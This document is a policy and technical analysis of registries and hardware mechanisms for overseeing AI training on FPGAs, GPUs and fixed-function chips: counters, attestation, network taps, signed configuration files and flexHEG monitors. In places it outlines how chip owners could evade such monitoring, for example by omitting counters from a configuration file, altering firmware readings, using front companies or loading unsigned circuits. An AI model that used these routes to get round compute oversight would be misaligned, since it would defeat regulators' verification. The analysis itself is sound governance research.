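The medical-device maker builds its FPGAs into ultrasound scanners. The trading firm keeps its cards in rented space at a stock exchange's data centre. The telecom operator has five devices in each of 10,000 base stations, and the AI developer has hybrid devices, with built-in AI processors, in one building.

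Of the four, only the developer needs to be in a registry of training hardware. If each of its devices completed 2 × 10^13 useful operations per second, the optimistic rate used earlier, the developer could do a training run the size of Llama 2 7B's in two and a half days and one the size of GPT-3's in nine. It would first have to build a training system that nobody has yet demonstrated on FPGAs. The telecom operator has the nominal computing power of 125 H100s but can't combine it for a training run, because its base stations have too little memory and slow connections to each other.

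### Five rules for deciding what to register

A government could choose what to register in at least five ways:

- by **chip type**, covering every FPGA
- by **computing power per chip**, covering devices with a TPP of 1,600 or more, the lowest level in 3A090
- by **quantity bought**, covering anyone who buys 1,000 or more FPGAs in a year
- by **facility power**, covering all computing hardware in a building that draws 5 megawatts or more
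- by **declared use**, covering hardware whose owner says it is for training neural networks

For simplicity, assume that each owner bought all its devices in the same year.

| Rule | Medical-device maker | Trading firm | Telecom operator | AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip type | Wrongly caught | Wrongly caught | Wrongly caught | Caught |
| Computing power per chip | Left alone | Left alone | Left alone | Missed |
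| Quantity bought | Left alone | Wrongly caught | Wrongly caught | Caught |
| Facility power | Left alone | Wrongly caught | Left alone | Missed |
| Declared use | Left alone | Left alone | Left alone | Caught if honest |

Registering every FPGA would catch the developer, but 52,300 of the 72,300 entries would be useless. In the real market, the share of useless entries would be far higher. At an average price of $50, which is only a guess, yearly FPGA sales of $10 billion come to 200 million devices. By comparison, DIGITIMES forecasts about 26 million high-end AI accelerators for 2027.

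A narrower rule that registered only FPGAs with built-in AI processors would do better, because it would cover the developer and exempt the other three. It could later cover a telecom operator too, since those processors also suit radio signals and the operator's next generation of equipment might contain them. The rule would also miss a developer who managed with ordinary FPGAs, though that developer would need many more of them.

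The limit on computing power per chip does not cover the developer because each device falls 400 short of it. Lowering the limit to 1,000 would cover the developer, but it would also cover a great many gaming graphics cards unless the registry exempted them. It would also make the registry rely more on computing power per chip, which is hard to determine for an FPGA.

The telecom operator owns two and a half times as many FPGAs as the developer, so any quantity limit low enough to catch the developer also catches the operator. The rule must also define who counts as the buyer. An operator normally buys finished radio units and may not know which chips are inside, while the company that makes the radios orders the FPGAs. Exempting chips inside finished equipment would spare the operator and catch the radio maker instead.

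A large company could also spread its purchases across several subsidiaries, so the regulator would have to count related companies together. The same problem arises in tax and banking law, and looking up who owns each company usually solves it.

### Registering buildings instead of chips

The rule on facility power gives the strangest result, because the trading firm has to register and the developer doesn't. At 100 watts each, the developer's 20,000 devices draw 2 megawatts, and host servers and cooling might double that to 4. The trading firm's cards draw much less, but they are in the exchange's data centre, which uses, say, 20 megawatts in total, so every tenant has to register.

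A 1-megawatt limit would cover the developer, and also the medical-device maker if its factory drew 1.5 megawatts. A meter at the gate measures only total power, whether it goes to FPGAs or ovens. Inspectors would have to look inside, or the rule would have to apply only to buildings used mainly for computing.

Scher and Thiergart considered registering data centres but concluded that tracking chips would be more reliable. They estimate that 5,000 H100s need about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and a state could hide a site that size. Developers are also getting better at training one model across several sites. Twenty buildings with 5,000 GPUs each might do the work of one with 100,000, and Scher and Thiergart think a state would accept a 30 per cent higher cost to split training this way. They also cite an estimate that more than 80 per cent of data-centre power goes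 to work other than AI, so a facility registry would mostly list buildings of no interest, some of them secret government sites.

These are good objections for GPUs, but electricity is a better clue to training on FPGAs, which use more of it for the same work. The developer's 20,000 devices would do about as much useful arithmetic as 1,000 current GPUs. By Scher and Thiergart's figure, 1,000 H100s would need about 1.2 megawatts, while the FPGAs would need 4. A developer who switched to FPGAs to stay off a chip registry would therefore need a more conspicuous building. Spreading the devices over many sites would make each building less noticeable, but training across sites would be even harder with FPGAs than with GPUs, because there are more devices to synchronize.

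### What a declaration is worth

Declared use is the only rule that classifies all four owners correctly, provided they are honest. It is cheap, and it is based on the hardware's purpose rather than its type. The wording has to be narrow. If the rule covered any use of AI, the medical-device maker would have to register because of a small neural network that sharpens ultrasound images, and the trading firm because of one that predicts prices.

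A dishonest developer would describe its building as a video-processing centre. The declaration still has some value, because prosecutors can use the false statement, as they did in the Singapore cases over Nvidia servers.

Declarations also go out of date, so owners of FPGAs and GPUs alike would have to report each change to or from AI training.

### A combined rule

None of the five rules is good enough alone, but they have different weaknesses, and parts of them can be combined. A government could require owners to register when their chips' combined TPP passes a limit at one site, or across several sites that work as one. According to Holland & Knight, the US already applies a limit of 12 million aggregate TPP to certain foreign access to data centres, though only chips under 3A090 and related entries require a licence there. A registry could count every chip that does AI arithmetic or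 could readily be switched to it.

With a limit of 1 million, only the developer would have to register. The trading firm has 114,000. The operator has 2 million in total, but that total wouldn't count because its base stations, which have 200 each, can't work as one system for training. The medical-device maker would be far below the limit even if all its scanners were in one room.

The owner would report a site, a total and a use instead of listing every device. To check the totals, the regulator would need sellers to report large sales of accelerator cards and hybrid devices, which make up a small part of the FPGA market. Ordinary FPGAs could stay out of the registry unless someone assembled them in very large numbers.

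This rule would not detect a buyer who used front companies and declared nothing. It would also need a fixed method for assigning each FPGA a TPP, such as a standard allowance per logic cell. Its main advantage is that the same limit applies to GPUs, custom chips and FPGAs, so a developer could not avoid it by switching to another type of chip.

### Resale and long lives

Registries of physical things decay as their owners sell them. Suppose a fraction *r* of devices change hands each year, and sellers fail to report a fraction *q* of those sales. If nothing corrects an entry once it is wrong, the share still correct after *t* years is

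$$(1 - rq)^t$$

If 10 per cent of devices are sold each year and a fifth of those sales go unreported, about 90 per cent of registry entries are still correct after five years and 67 per cent after twenty. Five years is a reasonable working life for an AI accelerator, but many FPGAs stay in use for much longer. Regular stocktaking would slow the decline in accuracy. A data centre can do this fairly easily, but a telecom operator would have to send people to 10,000 sites.

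The threshold would also go out of date over twenty years. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of AI ability by a factor of about three every year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^25 operations today would take about 1.2 × 10^23 in four years, and the number of FPGAs needed in the earlier example would fall from 200,000 to about 2,500. The number of GPUs needed would fall just as fast, from 10,000 to about 120, and the trend may not last that long. Still, a government can't safely assume that a device too weak to register when new will stay unimportant until its owner scraps it.

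### Stock that is already sold

Any chip registry would have to account for chips already in use. Scher and Thiergart note that millions of AI chips exist without any central record, although sales data and self-reporting could help locate many of them. FPGAs are harder to trace because their makers have sold them through distributors to all kinds of industries for decades. A hospital that owns one of the hypothetical scanners probably doesn't know that it contains an FPGA, so asking the hospital to register the chip would achieve little.

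According to Shavit, unregistered chips set a minimum size for the training runs that a monitoring system can reliably detect. Unregistered FPGAs raise that minimum very little compared with unregistered GPUs. Someone with 5,000 unregistered hybrid FPGAs, each completing 2 × 10^13 useful operations per second, could do a run of about 1.6 × 10^24 operations in six months, roughly twice the size of Llama 3 8B's. In the same time, 100,000 unregistered older GPUs, each completing 10^14 useful operations per second, could do 1.6 × 10^26, a hundred times as many. A regulator with limited staff should therefore look for the GPUs first.

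### FPGA makers outside the United States

AMD and Altera dominate the market for large FPGAs, so a US registry could cover most of the devices that might be useful for training. It would cover less of the market for small FPGAs. Makers outside the US include NanoXplore in France, Cologne Chip in Germany, and several Chinese companies, such as Gowin, Anlogic, Pango Microsystems and Fudan Microelectronics.

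The US government can't make a Chinese company report sales to Chinese customers. An international registry could cover those sales only if the Chinese government agreed to take part and let others check its figures. Chinese firms can also use domestic foundries for older processes, so even the production totals could remain unknown abroad.

This gap is fairly small for AI training now because most Chinese FPGAs use 22 nm or older processes. A device with 1,000 multipliers at 200 MHz peaks at 4 × 10^11 operations per second. Matching the useful output of the hypothetical developer's building would take a million of these devices, even if every multiplier was constantly busy. A Chinese developer who wanted hardware without an American sales record could use Huawei's accelerators instead. The gap would grow if Chinese makers began to sell large hybrid devices with AI processors, and a registry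 would then need to treat those devices like any other accelerator.

A badly scoped US rule could widen the gap. If American FPGAs came with twenty years of reporting duties and Chinese ones did not, the medical-device maker would have a reason to design its next scanner around a Chinese part. Officials would then lose the sales records they can demand now and gain no information about AI.

### Privacy and compliance costs

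The work a registry requires depends mostly on how many devices irrelevant to AI it includes. If confirming each entry took ten minutes a year, the telecom operator would spend about 8,300 hours a year on its 50,000 devices, the work of four or five full-time employees, and the government would learn nothing useful about AI. Under the combined rule, the operator would spend almost no time on this. The AI developer would report one site and keep an inventory that it probably needs anyway.

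A rule that covered every FPGA would also apply to students and hobbyists, who can buy a small board for less than $100. Before anyone sets up a registry, Sastry and colleagues want to know how far it could exempt small users and how an oppressive government might misuse it. They point out that governments already track some private transactions. US businesses, for instance, must report cash payments above $10,000. A minimum purchase size for chips would similarly exempt ordinary buyers while still recording large purchases.

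Secrecy is a bigger problem with FPGAs than with data-centre GPUs because a complete list would include those in missiles, fighter jets and core mobile network equipment. No government would give that list to an international body, and even a domestic list would be a valuable target for spies. Trading firms also have commercial reasons for caution, since others could learn something about a firm's strategy from the number of cards it keeps at each exchange. Excluding devices built into other equipment would remove most of the military problem and most of the paperwork.

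### The FPGA data hub

The Atlantic Council has proposed a data hub for the FPGA supply chain, which is meant to help the United States reliably get FPGAs it can trust. The hub is not intended for overseeing AI, which would require different records. To judge the risk of a shortage, an official needs to know which factories make a part, who depends on it and what could replace it, but not where each device is now.

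The hub could still help a registry with one of its harder problems, telling AI orders from ordinary ones. If the hub's data showed that instrument makers usually bought a certain model a few hundred at a time, an order for 20,000 from a company that doesn't make instruments would stand out. Totals by model and industry would be enough, so companies wouldn't have to disclose what each customer does with its devices.

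Companies that expect a hub to help them through a shortage have a reason to give it accurate figures, but they would have less reason if the same figures were used for enforcement and might lead to an investigation of their customers. A government that wanted both to manage shortages and to enforce its rules would do better to keep company-level sales reports in a separate registry and share only totals between the registry and the hub.

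## Monitoring what a reprogrammable chip computes

Even a complete and accurate registry can't show whether a chip is training a model, because the chip's owner, address and model number stay the same when its job changes. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats location checks and activity reports as separate mechanisms. Location checks help officials find smuggled chips, while activity reports could cover how much computing a training run used, what data went into it and which techniques the developer applied. Most methods of producing these reports were designed for GPUs and similar accelerators, and some depend on circuits that an FPGA's owner could remove by loading another configuration file.

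### Monitoring a GPU or custom accelerator

The most direct method is to count operations. Many processors contain activity counters, also called performance counters, which are small circuits that add one each time a particular event happens. According to Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Nvidia's H100 already counts arithmetic operations, instructions, memory accesses and traffic on its links. If *c_i* is the operation count on chip *i*, the computing that a cluster did between times *t*₀ and *t*₁ is

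$$C = \sum_i \left[c_i(t_1) - c_i(t_0)\right]$$

If the readings were accurate, an official could see when the total number of operations passed a limit such as 10^25, but could not tell from that total whether the GPUs had trained one large model, trained a thousand small ones or answered customers' questions.

The difficulty is making sure the readings are accurate. Engineers designed these counters for debugging, and Ansari points out that an owner can access them through firmware, the low-level software stored on a device. A regulator could use them with a cooperative cloud company but not with an owner who had a reason to change them.

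**Signed usage reports** are meant to make the evidence harder to fake. They rely on attestation, in which a device signs a statement about itself with a secret key that its owner can't read. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes one type, called "workload certificates". When loading a job, the developer declares whether it is training or inference and where in memory the weights and data will be. System software that the chip checked at start-up can then examine the job and issue a signed certificate, which the developer can show to a regulator without revealing the model.

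Petrie and Aarne (2025) report in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that in April 2025, Nvidia's early version of the necessary security features covered a single server, and Nvidia did not claim that it could withstand sophisticated physical tampering. They also note that a developer can run other software that produces no certificates. To rule out undeclared training, a regulator would need to account for all the chip's working time.

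In **workload classification**, a program learns to recognise AI training from its side effects, such as power use, network traffic, memory traffic and how busy the processor cores are. Ansari reports that classifiers have identified training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model. Even at that accuracy, most flags could be wrong if training is rare. Suppose that 1 per cent of the jobs in a data centre are training, and that the classifier is right 95 per cent of the time about both training and other work. Among 1,000 jobs, it would flag nine or ten real training runs and about 50 other jobs, so roughly five flags in six would be wrong. Nobody has systematically tested how well these classifiers work when an owner tries to mislead them.

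Power and network traffic can also be measured from outside the chip. Training BLOOM, a language model from 2022, drew an average of about 150 kilowatts. A meter can detect a steady load like that, but a weather simulation may produce a similar one. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would raise a false alarm.

Network traffic contains more information. A network tap is a device that copies the data on a link without interrupting it. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (Cankaya) describes a system in which the tap computes a hash of the data, a short number that changes if anyone alters a single bit. The inspector receives the hashes and the operator keeps the data. The inspector can later ask for any part of the data, check that it matches the hash and compare it with what the operator declared.

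Cankaya estimates that taps between a data centre and the outside world would cost less than 0.01 per cent of the data centre's price, or under $1 million for a $10 billion site. Cankaya puts the cost of taps on the links between its chips at 0.2 to 1.5 per cent, or $20 million to $150 million for the same site. Inspectors could check a random sample of the operator's records. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues calculate in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) that if an operator misreported 0.1 per cent of its records, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record.

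### How ready these mechanisms are

Ansari rates 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale. "Currently deployable" mechanisms have working prototypes or products. "Near-term" mechanisms still need engineering work but no fundamental research. A mechanism that "requires R&D" is plausible but has no working prototype, and a "speculative" one is only a concept. Some mechanisms have several ratings because their simple versions are further along than their demanding ones.

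| Rating | Monitoring | Verification | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Cloud billing records; workload classification with cooperative owners; coarse power monitoring; trade-data analysis | Physical inspection | Refusal of cloud access; export controls; reporting rules for large training runs; restrictions on chipmaking equipment |
| Near-term | Classification that withstands deception; power monitoring that identifies AI; customer identity checks; software location checks; chip registries | Attestation with existing commercial features | Limits on cluster size from outside the chip; wider controls on chip production |
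| Requires R&D | Secure on-chip counting of operations; location checks built into hardware | Attestation of AI workloads; cryptographic proof of training; flexHEG reports; attestation that withstands a hostile state | Built-in off-switches; remote disablement; licences that the chip enforces |
| Speculative | None | Joint cryptographic approval of training runs | Limits on links built into the chip; remote disablement, for political reasons |

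Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG) is a proposal to place an auditable monitoring processor beside each accelerator, inside an enclosure that reveals or responds to tampering.

Most mechanisms in the top row need an honest owner or an on-site inspector. Most of those that might work against a dishonest state are in the third row. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. Ansari based the ratings on published work, not new tests, and chose the more cautious rating where sources disagreed. On-chip counting has a low rating even though the H100 already counts its operations, because the counters aren't protected against tampering by the chip's owner.

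None of the 20 mechanisms is specific to FPGAs. Inspection, customer checks and billing records would work much the same for them, but on-chip counting and workload classification would be harder.

### What changes on an FPGA

A GPU's counters are built into the chip when it is made, so software can misuse them but can't remove them. On an FPGA, a counter made of logic cells exists only while the file that contains it is loaded. Whoever writes the next file can leave the counter out, perhaps just to save space. Monitoring therefore has to rely on parts of the device that the owner can't change, on evidence of which file is loaded, or on measurements from outside.

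The fixed parts of a modern FPGA usually include the circuit that loads the configuration file, the multipliers and the high-speed links. A maker could add protected counters to these parts. Counters on the links and the memory connections would be useful because training a large model moves a lot of data. But they would give only a rough count of the device's operations, since one circuit might do ten operations for each byte it reads and another a thousand. Counters on the multipliers would be more precise, though they would miss any arithmetic done in the logic cells.

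Hybrid devices are easier to monitor. The AI processors in AMD's Versal AI Core series have their own activity counters that no configuration file can remove. GPU-style counting would therefore work best on the FPGAs best suited to training, if makers protected the counters.

Enforcement features depend on fixed silicon too. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes filling a chip with small security blocks that stop it from working without a valid licence. According to Ansari, each block has fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up about half a per cent of an H100. On an FPGA, the blocks would have to go in the hardened parts. New protections would also spread slowly, because FPGA models stay in production for so long.

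Workload classification loses some of its signals on a reprogrammable chip. A circuit that performs one calculation in a fixed sequence has no instructions to count and no processor cores whose activity a program could measure. Power use can still be measured, but how much computing it represents depends heavily on the circuit. The training circuit that Tian and colleagues built could do at most 1.8 × 10^10 operations per joule. A device that did 2 × 10^13 operations per second on 100 watts would do about eleven times as many per joule. An official who knew only the electricity use could therefore misjudge the amount of computing by more than a factor of ten. There is also no public example yet of large-scale training on FPGAs for a classifier to learn from.

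Network taps don't have this problem because they record data without depending on the chip that sent it. A training cluster of FPGAs would have more links than a GPU cluster, so taps inside the building would have to record more data but would also collect more evidence.

Inspectors might find it easier to check a calculation by repeating it on an FPGA than on a GPU. GPUs can give slightly different results if they add numbers in a different order, which makes an exact comparison harder. An FPGA circuit that always adds in the same order would produce identical results. To repeat the calculation, inspectors would need the configuration file and a device of the same model.

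### Signed configuration files and device identity

Many FPGAs can already reject configuration files that weren't signed with the right key. The designer's software computes a hash of the file and signs it with a private key. The FPGA stores the matching public key, or a hash of it, in memory that can be written only once. When someone loads a file, a fixed circuit recomputes the file's hash and rejects the file if the signature isn't valid for that hash.

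NSA's *DoD Microelectronics* (2024), which gives guidance for US military systems, lists the swapping of a configuration file among the main threats. It tells programmes to authenticate the device and to check the file every time it loads. These checks protect the owner from outsiders, but in AI oversight the owner may be the one whose file needs checking. An owner who holds the signing key can sign a training circuit as easily as a video-processing one.

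A regulator would therefore need either a share in controlling the key or a signed report of what is loaded. To get a report, the regulator would send the device a random number *r*, and the device would reply with

$$\sigma = \text{Sign}_{K}\big(H(\text{file}),\, r\big)$$

where *H*(file) is the hash of the loaded file and *K* is a secret key unique to that device. The key shows which device replied, and the random number prevents anyone from sending an old reply again. The key and the signing circuit would both have to be in the fixed part of the FPGA.

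A single check at start-up is not enough, because modern FPGAs can replace part of their configuration while the rest keeps running (Janson and Zaeske, 2025). Monitoring would have to cover each later change, or the fixed part of the device would have to block them.

The regulator also can't learn anything from the hash of a file it has never seen. This would be a minor problem with a telecom operator whose 50,000 devices all run a few standard files, because the regulator could examine each file once and then look for its hash. A research laboratory that compiles new circuits every day would be much harder to monitor. If the file contains a general matrix processor, its hash would stay the same when the owner switched from inference to training, so the regulator would also need attestation of the software, as it would for a GPU.

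Researchers have found weaknesses in the configuration security of several widely used FPGA families, including some that makers can't fix in devices they have already sold. How much these weaknesses matter depends on whom a regulator is trying to stop. Ansari distinguishes commercial companies, well-resourced groups and states, and argues that tampering should at least leave evidence that inspectors can find, as in nuclear verification. Signed files and occasional inspections might be enough to stop a company that wants to avoid paperwork, but stopping a state with its own chip laboratories would take much stronger physical protection.

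### Control by cloud providers

Cloud services show that a company can let strangers design circuits for its FPGAs and still control what gets loaded. Amazon has rented out FPGAs since 2017. It divides each device into a part that the customer fills and a part that Amazon controls, called the shell, which connects the device to the server. Customers can't change the shell. They submit a compiled design instead of loading their own configuration files. Amazon's software checks the design against a set of rules, combines it with the shell and generates the configuration file. Amazon keeps that file and loads it when the customer asks for it.

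The shell consists largely of reprogrammable logic, but customers can't alter it because Amazon controls the loading. A counter made of logic cells can therefore be reliable, as long as someone other than the user decides which files go onto the device. A provider could count the data passing through its shell, record the hash of each design and keep both with the customer's name and hours of use.

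Amazon's rules are meant to protect its hardware and other customers, and they allow designs that train neural networks. If a government asked providers to identify training circuits, they might find it as hard as foundries do to tell what a customer's design is for. But a provider would have a copy of the design for experts to study, whereas no outsider has one when an owner loads files onto its own devices.

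Customers may not want the provider to see their designs. Researchers have developed trusted execution environments for FPGAs, which keep a customer's work secret from the provider. *WADJET* (2026), a proposal for authorising whole jobs on FPGA accelerators, cites two, SGX-FPGA and Salus. This secrecy would make the provider's own checks less useful, but the attestation in these systems could give a regulator direct evidence of what was running.

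Some devices also have fixed circuits that can limit what a loaded circuit does. *A Design Flow to Securely Isolate FPGA Bus Transactions in Heterogeneous SoCs* combines an AMD device's memory-management unit with a design-checking tool and secure start-up so that circuits sharing the device can't interfere with each other, and tests this on a railway system with two AI units. The aim is safety, but a regulator could use the same kind of control to keep a monitoring circuit separate from the work it monitors.

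### FPGAs as the monitor

FPGAs could help with oversight by monitoring other chips. A monitoring chip has to be trustworthy to people who don't trust each other, such as two rival governments. If a company in one country designed the chip as an ASIC, the other country might suspect a hidden function. An FPGA's manufacturer doesn't know what circuit the device will hold, so it would be harder to build in a function aimed at that circuit.

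In Moyer's *Are FPGAs More Secure Than Processors*, a product manager at OneSpin similarly argues that the user controls the final customisation. OneSpin has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells design-checking software, but an article in Communications of the ACM also credits FPGAs with significant security benefits despite their size, cost and power use.

Petrie and Aarne suggest running some or all of a flexHEG monitor's logic on FPGAs. Both sides could inspect the configuration file, and an FPGA's regular grid of cells might make physical tampering easier to spot. Engineers could also load different versions of the same circuit onto different devices, which would defeat many kinds of sabotage that depend on knowing the exact layout.

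A reprogrammable monitor is also easier to correct. Dark Reading's *Meet FPGA* points out that owners can fix a vulnerability by loading a new circuit definition. Rules for AI will probably change during a monitor's life, and *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024) proposes that governments be able to change them "without retooling the hardware". New software on an ordinary processor could provide some of this flexibility, but it couldn't replace a faulty circuit.

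Prototypes built on reprogrammable chips are also cheap, because they need no masks. ACM Queue describes how chip companies already try out their own designs this way, and DataCentreNews UK reports that Siemens used an FPGA-based platform to test an Nvidia chip design before the first chips were made.

FPGAs' slow arithmetic makes them poor at training but matters less for monitoring. Petrie and Aarne want a monitor that can repeat the work of one of the 192 processing blocks in an Nvidia Blackwell chip. The whole chip peaks at about 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second, so one block peaks at about 1.3 × 10^13. The multipliers on AMD's U50 card could do a little over a quarter of that, enough to check samples, and a hybrid device might keep up completely. Network monitoring needs even less arithmetic. Cankaya says that mid-range FPGAs can hash data as fast as it arrives on the fastest current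 links, and that the German stock exchange already uses FPGA-based taps.

### Prototypes for flexHEG and treaty verification

The flexHEG memo of August 2024 gave the end of 2025 as the hoped-for date for convincing prototypes. Petrie and Aarne mention one existing prototype, which measures an accelerator's power use at high resolution. No FPGA prototype of a complete flexHEG monitor appears to have been published. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) recommends building on open-source security processors such as OpenTitan. OpenTitan's developers already test it on FPGA boards, so this part of the work could build on what they have done.

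For treaty verification, Cankaya and colleagues propose an FPGA-based gateway between a data centre and the outside world that would not require either side to trust the other's processors. The gateway would remove unnecessary information from network messages, hash their contents and send only the hashes to the inspecting country. An optical splitter would give the data centre's operator a copy of everything the inspectors received, so the operator could check that no trade secrets were leaving.

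No one has tested the design as a whole. A Python simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second, more than 2,500 times as much. The simulation's speed is a poor guide to the final hardware's speed, because other researchers have built similar traffic filters that run at 100 gigabits per second. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration in a few months, with one AI server, one gateway and one server for checking.

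The wider system around such a gateway is also at an early stage. Cankaya calls the plan in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* a working draft and asks specialists to point out its mistakes.

Adding monitors to existing data centres would save time. Petrie and Aarne estimate that accelerators with built-in flexHEG hardware would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace older ones in leading AI work. Cost would limit where FPGAs made sense, though. Petrie and Aarne's rough guess is that a cost increase of 1 to 2 per cent would be bearable in normal circumstances. On a $17,000 accelerator that is $170 to $340, far less than the $8,000 price of a U280 card. A few FPGAs at the edge of a data centre would be affordable, but a monitor for each accelerator would need a much smaller FPGA or eventually an ASIC. Hundreds of thousands of identical monitors would easily justify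 a custom chip, but it would lack some of the trust advantages that make an FPGA attractive.

### Trust in the chip and its tools

An FPGA's maker may not know what design a customer will later load, but it knows the fixed parts that every design relies on, including the circuit that loads and checks the configuration file. In *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) examined ways to detect tampering during chip design and production. They concluded that no single technique gives enough protection and recommended several layers of defence. A small FPGA made on an older process would probably be easier to inspect than the largest ones.

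The design software can also hide functions from inspectors. They can read a circuit's description line by line, but the chip is loaded with a file that the vendor's software produces from that description. The NSA guidance lists a modified design suite as a separate threat. One of its remedies is a reproducible build, in which people run the same software on the same description and check that they get identical files. This can reveal tampering with one copy of the software, but not a hidden function that the vendor put into every copy. Volunteers have written open-source tools for some small FPGAs, which allow an independent check, but the largest devices still depend mainly on their vendors' software.

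Being able to update a monitor is useful only if the right people control the updates. A government that could load a new file without anyone else's approval could switch the monitoring off or turn it into surveillance. FlexHEG's designers would therefore require several named parties to approve each update. Petrie and Aarne also suggest putting three processors from different manufacturers in one monitor and acting on the result that at least two of them produce.

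None of these problems is unique to FPGAs. An ASIC also depends on a manufacturer and design software, and its circuit is harder to correct. FPGAs look like a good choice for early monitors, particularly if the two sides can observe what each device sends and don't have to trust its internal workings.

### What a fixed function can prove

Some claims about a fixed-function chip take much less monitoring to verify. Taalas's HC1 cannot train a new model because its weights are in the circuit. Once inspectors have confirmed that a device is an HC1, they don't need counters or signed reports to know that it isn't training a model. They could test a random sample of devices by turning off the adapters, entering a set of prompts and comparing the answers with those of a reference copy of Llama 3.1 8B.

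The next table compares the evidence that three claims would require.

| Claim | GPU | FPGA | Chip built for one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| It isn't training a new model | Attestation of its software, or protected counters and traffic records | Attestation of its file, and of its software if the circuit is a processor | Inspection to confirm the type of chip |
| It runs only an approved model | Attestation of the software and weights | Attestation of the file, the weights and any software | The same inspection, plus a check of the adapters |
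| It stayed below a limit on operations | Protected counters | Protected counters in the fixed parts, which may miss some arithmetic | A reliable count of the tokens it processed |

The last claim is simpler for a one-model chip because each token takes a roughly known amount of arithmetic. For a model with 8 billion weights, each token takes about 16 billion operations, plus some that depend on the length of the text.

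These guarantees don't cover what users asked the model or what they did with the answers. A developer could use those answers to train another model on different hardware. Inspectors would also have to make sure that the building contained no other accelerators. A chip sold as "inference-only" offers no such guarantee if it is programmable, as OpenAI's Jalapeño is.

An FPGA can support similar claims while a narrow circuit stays loaded. If the circuit cannot change a model's weights and the device's attestation is reliable, a regulator can be fairly confident that the chip isn't training a model. On an ordinary FPGA, this holds only until someone loads another configuration file. A few FPGAs, used mainly in spacecraft and military equipment, can be configured only once, after which their circuits are as permanent as an ASIC's.
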